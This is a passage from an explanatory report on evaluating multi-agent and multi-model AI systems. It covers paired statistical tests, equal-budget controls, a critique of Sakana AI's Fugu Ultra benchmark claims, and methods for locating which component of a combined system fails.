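The combination solved 138 tasks and the oracle union contains 118, so the combination solved at least 20 tasks that neither model solved in its single attempt. Choosing between the two models' first answers cannot explain these tasks, but luck or extra computation might. The strong model at matched budget solved 124 tasks, so at least six of those were also outside the union. To find tasks that need both models, the evaluator should give each model repeated attempts and recalculate the union.

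Patel and colleagues computed an oracle union on the business questions by taking the best of the three models' answers to each one. The average score rose from 88.4% for the best single model to 92.8%. These are average scores, not shares of tasks solved, because answers earned partial credit. They conclude that one model often covers what another misses. Some of the increase may be chance, since the best of three answers from the same model would also beat that model's average. The right comparison would be the best of three attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

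When answers can earn partial credit, a composer can also beat the oracle union without adding anything new, by merging good parts of different answers. Only 6.2% of the checklist points were missed by all three models, so a composer that kept every correct point would cover the other 93.8%.

### Comparing task by task

A lead of 14 tasks could be luck. To check, the evaluator counts how often the combination and the matched-budget control disagree.

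| | Control solved it | Control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Combination solved it | 112 | 26 |
| Combination failed | 12 | 50 |

The two arrangements did equally well on 162 tasks, which say nothing about which is better. The combination won 26 of the other 38 and lost 12. If the arrangements were equally good, each of these 38 tasks would be like a coin toss. *McNemar's exact test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

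$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{38}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{38} \approx 0.034$$

An approximate 95% interval for the gain uses the number of wins b, the number of losses c and the number of tasks n:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 0.07 \pm 0.06$$

The gain is therefore probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points. If the evaluator had treated the scores as results from two separate sets of tasks, the interval would have run from about −2 to 16 points and included zero. Pairing the scores by task removes much of the uncertainty caused by differences in task difficulty.

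A fair comparison counts the questions a team loses as well as those it gains. On one set of questions, Tran and Kiela found 72 that a team answered correctly and a single agent got wrong, and 124 where the reverse was true. Reporting only the 72 would make the team look valuable, even though it answered fewer questions correctly overall.

Five runs of one task are not five separate tasks, and an analysis should account for this. Gao and colleagues ran 100 problems five times each. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, only the divided version succeeded in 49 of the 500 cases, and only the single call succeeded in 5. McNemar's test treats all 500 cases as independent, which can overstate the certainty, so their main analysis averaged the difference for each problem over its five runs. They then used a *permutation test*, which flipped the signs of these 100 differences at random 200,000 times and counted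 how often the total was as large as the real one. It still showed a clear gain for all five models tested this way. They also applied a stricter threshold, because testing several models raises the chance that one of them appears to improve by luck.

### One agent or several at equal cost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google-led study, is one of the largest controlled comparisons of single agents and multi-agent teams. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks, and the revised version covers 260 configurations. In the first kind of team the agents work separately, in the second they report to an orchestrator, and in the third they debate as equals. The fourth combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

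The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for single agents, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent could read company filings while others studied the news or the firm's operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every type of team did worse than single agents. Teams whose agents worked separately scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for single agents, a relative drop of 70%. Each step in these tasks depends on the one before, so there was little work to divide. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change relative to single agents was −0.3%.

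Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of reasoning rounds, but did not match the number of tokens. They report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. The financial result therefore shows that a team can help when the work divides naturally, but not that a team would beat a single agent using the same number of tokens.

They also offer a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The rule holds only loosely, even in their own data. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, single agents averaged only 34.4%, but teams with an orchestrator did worse, at 27.8%.

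Yang and Shi tested this rule on customer-service conversations in which an AI model played the customer. The team consisted of copies of one model acting as an orchestrator, an agent with database access, and an adviser on company policy. It could write about four times as many tokens as the single agent wrote in a typical long conversation. The team did not significantly outperform the single agent in any pairing of model and subject area, and in the main analysis it scored 28 points lower on average. The rule predicted a gain in the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

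The team had a serious design fault. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it carried out the order as written only about a quarter of the time. A fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with it. Their results are evidence against this particular team, and a better-built one might do much better. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. In one case near the 45% threshold, using a different customer model turned a tie into a 10-point gain for the team.

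Yang and Shi also describe a statistical trap in any test of such a rule. If a single agent scores low by bad luck, the team's gain over it looks larger, and if it scores high by good luck, the gain looks smaller. A plot of gains against single-agent scores therefore slopes downwards even if ability has no effect on the gain. If β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences, the measured slope approaches

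$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

With no true effect (β = 0) and λ = 0.8, the measured slope is still −0.2. Measuring the single agent's ability on other tasks fixes this. When Yang and Shi did so, the interval for the slope ran from −1.51 to +0.68, too wide to show whether gains shrink as models improve.

Other studies from 2026 mostly found no advantage for teams when compute was equal. Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts. With 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000, the scores were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did better than the single agent when the budget was only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, and one kind of team also did better when random words replaced 70% of the text. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*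 (2026), a team had the highest average score, but its lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80) and it needed 1.8 times as many calls.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single attempt by one model, but 53 of these wins disappeared when the single model could make several attempts. Most of those 53 wins had been small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical tests of whether multi-agent systems help, so the proportion of wins that disappear may be lower in other studies.

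*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* reports the opposite result. With comparable compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting over repeated answers, and mixture-of-agents, in which one model merges the answers of several others, scored 2.7 points higher. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting when both used the same number of tokens. The quality of the model that merges the answers and the variety of models that supply them may each explain part of this disagreement.

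Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason why a single agent should do at least as well. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything in the single agent's context, and M is the messages that a team writes from it, then

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$$

where I measures how much information one thing gives about another. Messages written from a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which real models do not. It also leaves out what a second model may have learned in training. If a strong solver supplies a fact that is neither in the prompt nor in the weak model's weights, the combination has information that the weak model lacked.

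Most of the teams in these studies were copies of one model, which limits what the studies show about task decomposition across models. They tested whether coordination helps, but not whether a second model adds knowledge. The Conductor's results suggest that this difference matters, since most of its lead with full budgets depended on using different workers. But variety alone is not enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the models' mistakes overlapped less, yet voting improved by only 0.3 points.

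### Tokens, calls or money

An equal-token comparison makes sense for copies of one model, but it is questionable when the models differ in price. A token from a small model can cost a tiny fraction of one from a large model. Counting them equally would penalise a combination for giving easy work to a cheaper model, which is often why the combination was built.

Gao and colleagues' method always uses more tokens than a single call, so they chose to ask whether the extra tokens improve the answers and cost less than moving to a larger model, instead of comparing the two at equal token counts. A manager call plans the work and assigns one subtask at a time, and fresh copies of the same model carry out the subtasks and save their notes and code in shared files. The table shows scores on 100 programming problems and the cost of running all of them once.

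| Model | Single call (%) | Cost | With manager (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4 | $0.41 | 81.2 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8 | $3.41 | 88.0 | $11.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | $18.95 | 92.4 | $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2 | $2.73 | 93.0 | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4 | $3.46 | 92.0 | $15.43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4 | $61.11 | – | – |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a manager is attractive for a user who wants correct programs at a low price. It costs about a tenth as much as Claude Fable 5 and scores 2.6 points higher, although the score difference could be due to chance (p = 0.56). An equal-token comparison would not have shown this saving.

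However, the price comparison does not show that dividing the problems was the best use of the money. Two single calls to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for each problem would cost $5.46, slightly less than the version with a manager. Gao and colleagues did not test whether making two attempts and choosing between them with the problem's public tests would do as well. Their manager received the results of such tests on 73 of the 100 problems, while the single call had no chance to correct its program. Claude Fable 5 also had no manager, because of the expense, so the table does not show its best possible score.

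Prices also change, and they vary between providers. Qwen3.8-27B with a manager costs less than Claude Fable 5 at the listed price, but the saving disappears if Qwen's price is 28% higher, which is within the range that providers charge. Discounts for repeated input can matter just as much. In one check by Yang and Shi, ignoring them would have overstated the cost of a Gemini agent by 42%.

Calls are the easiest resource to count and a sensible budget when a service limits the number of requests. But calls vary in length, and on the same problems, Qwen3.8-27B wrote more than twenty times as many tokens per call as either GPT-5.6 model.

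The right budget therefore depends on the question. An evaluator should match tokens when testing whether communication between copies of one model helps. Matching money is usually better when testing what a user could achieve with several models, and the controls should then include the cheapest model with as many attempts as the same sum will buy. If the evaluator also records the tokens each model read and wrote, others can recalculate the costs when prices change. A comparison at a single budget can still mislead. The Conductor's lead, for example, was much smaller with full budgets, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison at two or more spending levels.

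## Reading a published result

Companies that sell multi-model systems often publish high scores without the controls that would explain them. Fugu, which Sakana AI released in June 2026, looks like a single model to the user, but an orchestrator passes the work to models from other companies. It is a useful example because Sakana AI lists its scores next to those of three models that Fugu calls. A reader can learn a good deal by subtracting the best of those three models' scores from Fugu's and checking where each number came from.

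### One worker or a workflow

Fugu has two versions. The base version builds on TRINITY and picks a single worker for each input. Like TRINITY, it chooses through a small added layer, but it assigns no roles. The orchestrator writes no text, so choosing a worker adds little delay.

To train the base version, Sakana AI first ran every worker several times on a large set of questions with known answers. If worker j has an average score of r̄ᵢⱼ on question i, the orchestrator learns to choose it with probability

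$$p_i(j) = \frac{\exp(\bar r_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\bar r_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where τ sets how strongly the target favours the best worker. Suppose three workers average 1, 0.5 and 0 on a question. With τ = 0.5, the targets are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Two workers that do equally well get equal targets, so training does not force an arbitrary choice between them.

A second stage adjusted the orchestrator with an evolution strategy like TRINITY's, using long tasks from coding assistants such as Claude Code. On these tasks, some models planned well but were less reliable when they had to edit files or use tools.

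On long tasks, the base version of Fugu chooses a model again at every turn. In one command-line task, GPT-5.5 started to merge two versions of a program and ran into a conflict. Fugu then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which found that neither version contained the required rule and worked out the rule from scratch.

The other version, Fugu Ultra, builds on the Conductor and also writes workflows of up to five steps. Its workers include Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and on long tasks they can use the user's files and tools as often as necessary.

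### Why the workers are isolated

If every worker saw everything the others had done, later workers would follow the approach of the first one to use the tools, even if it was wrong, and add little of their own. Sakana AI calls this *orchestration collapse*.

Ultra therefore isolates the workers within a workflow. Each worker sees its own tool calls and their results, and sees another worker's output only if the access list includes it. The software also records which worker made each call, so the result goes back to that worker. When a follow-up message from the user starts a new workflow, the workers can see the tool calls from earlier workflows, so they don't have to open the same files and repeat the same searches.

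A task from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, shows the benefit. A program reported a failed validation when a user added a second device for one-time passwords. Claude Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server code but did not find the cause. Ultra then had GPT-5.5 take a fresh look at the problem, and it found the fault in the user's program, where two processes interfered with each other. Opus used this finding to write the correct fix. If GPT-5.5 had started from Opus's full history, it might have kept searching the server code.

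However, this is one selected example, and Sakana AI does not report scores for a version of Ultra without isolation, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Ultra against its best worker

The table compares both versions of Fugu with whichever of the three named workers scored highest on each benchmark. All scores are percentages, and the leads are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Ultra | Best worker | Ultra's lead | Base version's lead | Source of the worker's score |
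|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | Gemini, 88.5 | +4.7 | +4.4 | Vals AI, a testing company |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 73.7 | Opus, 69.2 | +4.5 | −10.2 | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 82.1 | GPT-5.5, 78.2 | +3.9 | +2.0 | OpenAI or public leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | GPT-5.5, 88.4 | +2.4 | −0.6 | Sakana AI |
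| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.6 | Opus, 84.2 | +2.4 | +0.9 | Sakana AI |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | Gemini, 94.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 | Google |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | Opus, 49.8 | +0.2 | −2.6 | Anthropic or Artificial Analysis |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | Opus and GPT-5.5, 20.6 | 0.0 | +1.1 | Public leaderboard |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | Gemini, 58.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 | Artificial Analysis |
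| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | GPT-5.5, 74.3 | −1.0 | +0.4 | Artificial Analysis |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | GPT-5.5, 94.8 | −1.2 | −8.2 | OpenAI |

Ultra leads on seven benchmarks, ties on one and trails on three. Its average lead is about 1.5 points. If Ultra and the best worker were equally good, the ten untied benchmarks would split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. The sizes of the differences favour Ultra more than the win count does, because three of its leads are close to 4 points or more and its largest deficit is 1.2 points.

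This comparison is demanding because the model Ultra is compared with can change from one benchmark to the next. A user who always called the same worker would do best with GPT-5.5, which averages 70.5% over the eleven benchmarks. Ultra averages 74.4%, 3.9 points higher. Picking the best worker for each benchmark alone would raise the average to 72.8%, so more than half of Ultra's lead over GPT-5.5 could come from choosing the right model for each kind of task.

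Comparing the base version with Ultra helps separate the benefit of choosing a good worker from the benefit of a good workflow. On LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, the base version passes each question to one worker, yet it scores within 0.3 points of Ultra on LiveCodeBench and equals it on GPQA Diamond. Ultra's workflows therefore add almost nothing to its leads on these two benchmarks. They may matter more on LiveCodeBench Pro, where Ultra beats the base version by 3 points, and on SWE-Bench Pro, where the difference is 14.7 points.

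Some workflows produce answers that no worker reached on its own. Ultra had Gemini and GPT-5.5 separately attempt a question about the game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*. Gemini used a wrong defence value and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule. A second call to Gemini compared the two attempts, kept the correct part of each and got the right answer. The question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, on which Ultra leads Opus by only 0.2 points, so such successes are either rare or offset by failures on other questions.

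### Where the baselines come from

A caption in Sakana AI's report attributes all scores other than Fugu's to the companies that make the models, but the appendix lists more sources, including public leaderboards, two testing firms and Sakana AI's own runs. Scores from different sources may not be comparable, because a score also depends on the *harness*, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and control flow during a test. If Ultra and a worker ran in different harnesses, part of the difference between their scores may come from the harnesses rather than from combining models.

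The lead on LiveCodeBench is the most doubtful. For Fugu's runs, Sakana AI changed the grading software to accept programs that read their input in a particular way. Sakana AI took the workers' scores from Vals AI, which has its own version of the test. If Vals AI's grader rejects such programs, the workers lost points that Ultra kept. Gao and colleagues' corrections to LiveCodeBench's grader show that such faults can change scores considerably.

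Earlier figures from the same company add to the doubt. In April 2026, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* announced a test version of the system and also listed Ultra at 93.2% on the same release of LiveCodeBench. But the best worker at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92.4%, so Ultra's lead was only 0.8 points. The lead grew to 4.7 points in June because the workers' listed scores fell, even though two of the three were newer models. Gemini 3.1, which is in both tables, fell from 90.3% to 88.5%. A change in how the workers were tested is a more likely explanation than a decline in their programming ability.

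On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference in harnesses may have put Ultra at a disadvantage. Fugu ran in Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, while the workers' scores came from their makers. In April, Sakana AI tested Gemini 3.1 in Mini-SWE-agent and got 48.4%, but the June table uses Google's figure of 54.2%. That 5.8-point gap is larger than Ultra's 4.5-point lead over Opus. If Opus would also score lower in the simple harness, Ultra's real lead is larger. The harness difference might also explain why the base version scored 10.2 points below Opus, although the base version may simply have chosen the wrong workers.

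The strongest evidence for Ultra comes from LiveCodeBench Pro and CharXiv Reasoning, because Sakana AI itself tested the best worker on them. Ultra leads by 2.4 points on both. To check the other results, an evaluator can run Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 in the harness Sakana AI used for Fugu, with the same corrections to the grader.

### One model in two harnesses

A difference in harnesses can look like a composition gain even when the other models contribute nothing. For example, a model might score 60% in a simple harness and 80% in one that does more to manage its context, the text it has available as it works. If an evaluator then combines this model with others in the second harness and also gets 80%, the combination seems to gain 20 points over the model's score in the simple harness, but it gains nothing over the model's score in the same harness. The single model should therefore have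 the same context management, tools and number of turns as the combination.

### Small leads and few runs

Ultra's results on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode are best read as ties. Its 1.2-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to two or three of the 198 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points. A paired test would be more precise, but it needs the results for each question. The lead on Humanity's Last Exam is five questions out of 2,500, and the deficit on SciCode is less than one of its 288 subproblems.

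The same calculation gives a margin of about 2.5 points for LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems. The 4.7-point lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but using more problems does not correct a difference in grading.

Sakana AI also tested Ultra on automated research, in which a system repeatedly edits the program that trains a small language model, runs the training and keeps any change that helps. *Bits per byte* measures how well the small model predicts text (lower is better). Each system ran 123 experiments over about 14 hours, and the researchers repeated this with three random seeds (starting points for the random numbers). They compared Ultra with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, but hid which results belonged to which of these three models.

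| System | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu Ultra | 0.9774 | 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 | 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 | 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 | 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Ultra's lead over Model C is 0.0007, while its own runs have a standard deviation of 0.0019. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2 + 0.0011^2}{3}} \approx 0.0013$$

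Ultra's lead over Model C is about half of this, so the test does not show that Ultra is better. Its lead over Model A is 0.0048, more than three times the standard error, and is more likely to be real. Sakana AI concludes that Ultra improves both peak performance and consistency, but Ultra's results varied more than those of Models A and C.

In another test, each system had one attempt to write a program that solves a Rubik's cube. The programs from Ultra and one competitor solved all 300 test cubes, while those from the other two competitors crashed on every cube. Testing on 300 cubes gives a good estimate of how well each program works, but each system wrote only one program, so the test is weak evidence of how often it would write a working one. A second attempt might have fixed the crashes, and would have been a fair use of a workflow's extra budget.

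Ultra had a larger advantage in a test on old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. Each system wrote a program to recover the reading order and improved it over many rounds. Ultra's program scored 0.776 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the best competitor's scored 0.642. However, the final programs were apparently scored on the same 25 pages that guided the improvements, so they may score lower on new pages.

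### What the money buys

Sakana AI ran the workers at maximum reasoning effort but did not give them the same total budget as Ultra. Ultra can use up to five workers on an input, and the benchmark results do not include token counts or cost per task. A fair test would let the best worker spend as much as Ultra on repeated attempts, and would also run Ultra's workflows with one worker in every role. Without these controls, we do not know how much of the 2.4-point lead on LiveCodeBench Pro comes from combining different models.

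*Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Ultra's price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with higher rates for very long inputs. These prices alone do not determine the cost of a task, because a workflow may use many more tokens than a single call. The article also lists what Sakana AI has not disclosed, including the training data, the size of the orchestrators and how they combine models. An outside evaluator can still measure the total bill and the time for each task.

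Some early users tested Fugu Ultra informally. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) describes a user who had Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 build the same simple game. Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, though the user liked Ultra's game less. AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Ultra very slow, taking 30 minutes on his usual coding tests. Business Standard's *Japan's Sakana AI says Fugu Ultra matches Mythos on certain benchmarks* quotes him comparing it with Anthropic's Fable 5: "It does not match Fable in real use". Other users praised its code reviews. These are single trials on tasks the users chose, so they cannot settle how good Ultra is, but they do show that cost and speed can vary greatly from one task to another.

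### A model generation and later versions

Sakana AI argues that Ultra's gains are as large as those from a new generation of models. It reports gains of 5 to 6% relative to the next best model on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. If this is right, a company could get the benefit of a new generation by coordinating existing models, without paying to train a larger one. Sakana AI also points out that both versions of Fugu beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, although Fugu used neither model as a worker.

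The company's own tables suggest that a new generation of models can raise scores by much more than Ultra's lead. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on SWE-Bench Pro in the April table, and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% in June. That 15.8-point rise is more than three times Ultra's lead, although Anthropic may have changed its harness in the meantime. The comparison with Mythos Preview is also weaker than it sounds. ETV Bharat's *Japanese AI Startup's Fugu Matches Anthropic's Fable & Mythos But Sparks Debate* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, so Fugu is ahead by less than two questions.

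In July, Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reported that Ultra's scores rose by up to 7.9 points after the company added the latest models to its pool of workers. That gain is larger than Ultra's biggest lead over its workers in June. A score for Ultra therefore needs a version number and a list of workers, because the same product name can refer to systems of very different strength. When v1.1 came out, The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* noted that all the figures came from Sakana AI and that nobody had independently verified them.

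Version 2 followed on 11 September 2026. According to Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), it had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which is the company's own internal test. The largest reported lead is on Chartography, a test of reasoning about visual data, where Ultra scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5. Sakana AI says that Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are not in the pool.

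A lead over a model outside the pool shows a buyer which product did better on that test. It does not measure composition gain, because one of the workers alone might also beat Fable 5 on Chartography. The announcement names three models that are not in the pool but does not fully list those that are. To measure the gain, an evaluator would need that list and each worker's score with the same harness and budget.

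## Finding which part failed

When a combination does no better than its best single model, the score alone doesn't show why. The decomposer may have split the task badly, the solver may have got a subtask wrong, or the composer may have misused good answers. An evaluator who guesses which part failed may replace the wrong model and get the same score.

### Three chances multiplied

If every part has to work, the chance of success is a product:

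$$P(\text{success}) = d \times s \times c$$

Here d is the chance that the division is sound, meaning that correct answers to its subtasks would be enough to solve the task. Given a sound division, s is the chance that the solver gets every necessary subtask right. Given correct answers, c is the chance that the composer combines them correctly. A model with a large compositionality gap may therefore have a low c. If d is 0.9, s is 0.8 and c is 0.95, the combination succeeds 68.4% of the time, even though each part looks fairly reliable.

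The product can understate success, because a composer sometimes reaches the right answer despite an earlier error. In Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' example with the missing word list, the model ignored two useless replies and solved the problem directly. If r is the chance of such a recovery, then

$$P(\text{success}) = dsc + (1 - ds)\,r$$

With r = 0.2, the 68.4% rises to 74.0%. A high r helps the user, but it can hide a weak decomposer or solver from the evaluator.

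Agents that work in several rounds have more chances both to recover from an error and to pass it on. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines both in failed multi-round runs and notes that several causes can interact in a single failure. The study left out successful runs, so it cannot show how often recovery works.

### How small error rates add up

The solver's factor, s, can fall quickly as the number of subtasks grows. Suppose a task has ten necessary subtasks and errors are independent across them. A solver that gets each subtask right 95% of the time gets all ten right in about 60% of tasks (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per subtask, it gets all ten right in about 90%.

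Checking can recover much of the loss. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong answers, never rejects a right one, and gives the solver one more try. Accuracy per subtask rises from 95% to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%, and the chance of ten right answers rises to about 89%. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would give about 93%. But both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the solver misreads a subquestion the same way every time, repetition uses more compute without fixing the error.

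Errors can also cluster in the same tasks, in which case multiplying the subtask accuracies underestimates s. In the extreme case, a solver gets all ten subtasks right in 95% of tasks and all ten wrong in the rest. Its average accuracy per subtask is still 95%, but s is also 95%, not the roughly 60% that multiplying gives. An evaluator should therefore count how often all the necessary answers are right rather than estimate s from average accuracy.

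### Faults outside the three roles

Before replacing any model, the evaluator should read some logs from failed runs, because the fault may be in the software between the models. *MASLab* (2025) reports on AgentVerse, a multi-agent system in which one step requires the model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors caused 57% of the failures on MATH and 53% on MMLU-Pro, and in those cases the system never produced a final answer. The researchers picked this case because its results were unusual, so the share will often be lower elsewhere.

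Sometimes the models are not at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

### Replacing one part at a time

To find the weak part, the evaluator replaces the parts with correct or stronger ones, in order, and keeps each replacement in place for the next test:

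1. Give the solver a correct division.
2. Give the composer correct answers to those subtasks.
3. Give the same prompt to a stronger composer.

The largest recovery usually points to the main fault. The following results are invented, for 200 tasks on which a combination showed no gain.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model at matched budget | 100 | 50 |
| Combination as built | 96 | 48 |
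| With a correct division | 120 | 60 |
| With correct subtask answers as well | 176 | 88 |
| With a stronger composer as well | 188 | 94 |

If we ignore recoveries, we can calculate all three factors from these scores. The original composer succeeds on 176 of 200 tasks when everything before it is right, so c is 88%. When we restore the solver's own answers, 120 of those 176 tasks still succeed, so s is about 68%. When we also restore the original division, 96 of those 120 still succeed, so d is 80%.

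The solver is the best part to improve. Perfect subtask answers alone would raise the score to about 0.80 × 0.88 = 70%, compared with 60% for perfect division alone and about 51% for the stronger composer alone. The solver might not look weak in a spot check, because if each task has four necessary subtasks and errors are independent, an s of 68% means it gets about 91% of subtasks right.

Several things can distort these tests. If the last subquestion repeats the original question, the composer only has to copy its correct answer. A stronger composer may solve the task without using the subanswers, so the evaluator should also run the composer on the original problem alone. A division written by hand may contain the main insight, as Zhou and colleagues conceded about theirs. The score with a correct division then shows what a perfect decomposer would achieve, which may be far beyond any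 available model.

### Splitting long texts

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, define sources of error by a similar kind of substitution. Their study, published at the ICLR 2026 conference, is about texts so long that models read them unreliably. A planner writes the instructions, each worker reads one chunk of the text, and a manager combines the replies. The system's score relative to a perfect one is

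$$\frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(y^*)} = \frac{S(h^*(a^*))}{S(y^*)} \times \frac{S(h(a^*))}{S(h^*(a^*))} \times \frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(h(a^*))}$$

where S is the score, y* is the correct answer, â is the workers' actual replies, a* is the best replies possible in the required format, h is the actual manager and h* is an ideal one. The first fraction measures what splitting the text loses, the second what the manager loses, and the third what the workers lose. The equation holds for any system, because the intermediate scores cancel out.

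Xu and colleagues could not observe the ideal replies or the ideal manager, so they varied the chunk size and inferred the main source of error from how the scores changed. They ran six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The table compares each model's score when it reads the whole text with its score when it serves as both workers and manager, at its best chunk size. The planner was always a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the scoring method varies between tasks.

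| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole | GPT-4o-mini, divided | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find, say, the second smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summaries | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

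The larger GPT-4o, reading the whole text at once, scored 0.33 on the number task and 1.00 on looking up values. Both smaller models beat it on the first task and matched it on the second. Dividing the text didn't help with the masked-character task, because the clues are spread over the whole script. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, Llama's score on that task fell to 0.04.

The comparison favours division in two ways. GPT-4o would probably also have gained from working in chunks, since it scored between 0.62 and 0.71 on number lists of up to 16,000 tokens. The divided scores also come from the best of seven chunk sizes. On the open questions, only one of the seven gave Llama a higher score than reading the whole text, and another tied. Testing five documents per chunk size was enough to find the best size, so an evaluator can check with little work whether a poor chunk size caused a null result.

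Xu and colleagues also argue that splitting a long enough text into chunks must outperform giving it whole to a single model, if the single model's losses grow faster than the length of the text and the losses per chunk stay bounded. The first condition does not always hold, since GPT-4o looked up values perfectly at every length they tested. These models date from 2024, and with newer ones, splitting may help only on much longer texts.

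The number task also shows how easy it is to blame the wrong part. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 8 and 9, and another contains 5, 6 and 7. The second smallest number overall is 5. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives 8 and 6, and no manager could recover the 5 from those replies. In the three-factor account, this is a faulty division. The planner avoided it by asking each worker for its two smallest numbers, which here gives 3, 8, 5 and 6. Xu and colleagues treat the benefit of such planned prompts as a reduction in the manager's errors, although the planner changed the workers' instructions too.

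### Which failures are common

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of failures from the logs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts first studied 150 logs closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. They agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's o1 then labelled logs on a larger scale, and the full collection has 1,642 logs.

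The most common failures were repeating a step (15.7%), acting inconsistently with the stated reasoning (13.2%), and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) puts about 42% of failures in the first group and 37% in the second, using figures from an earlier version of the study.

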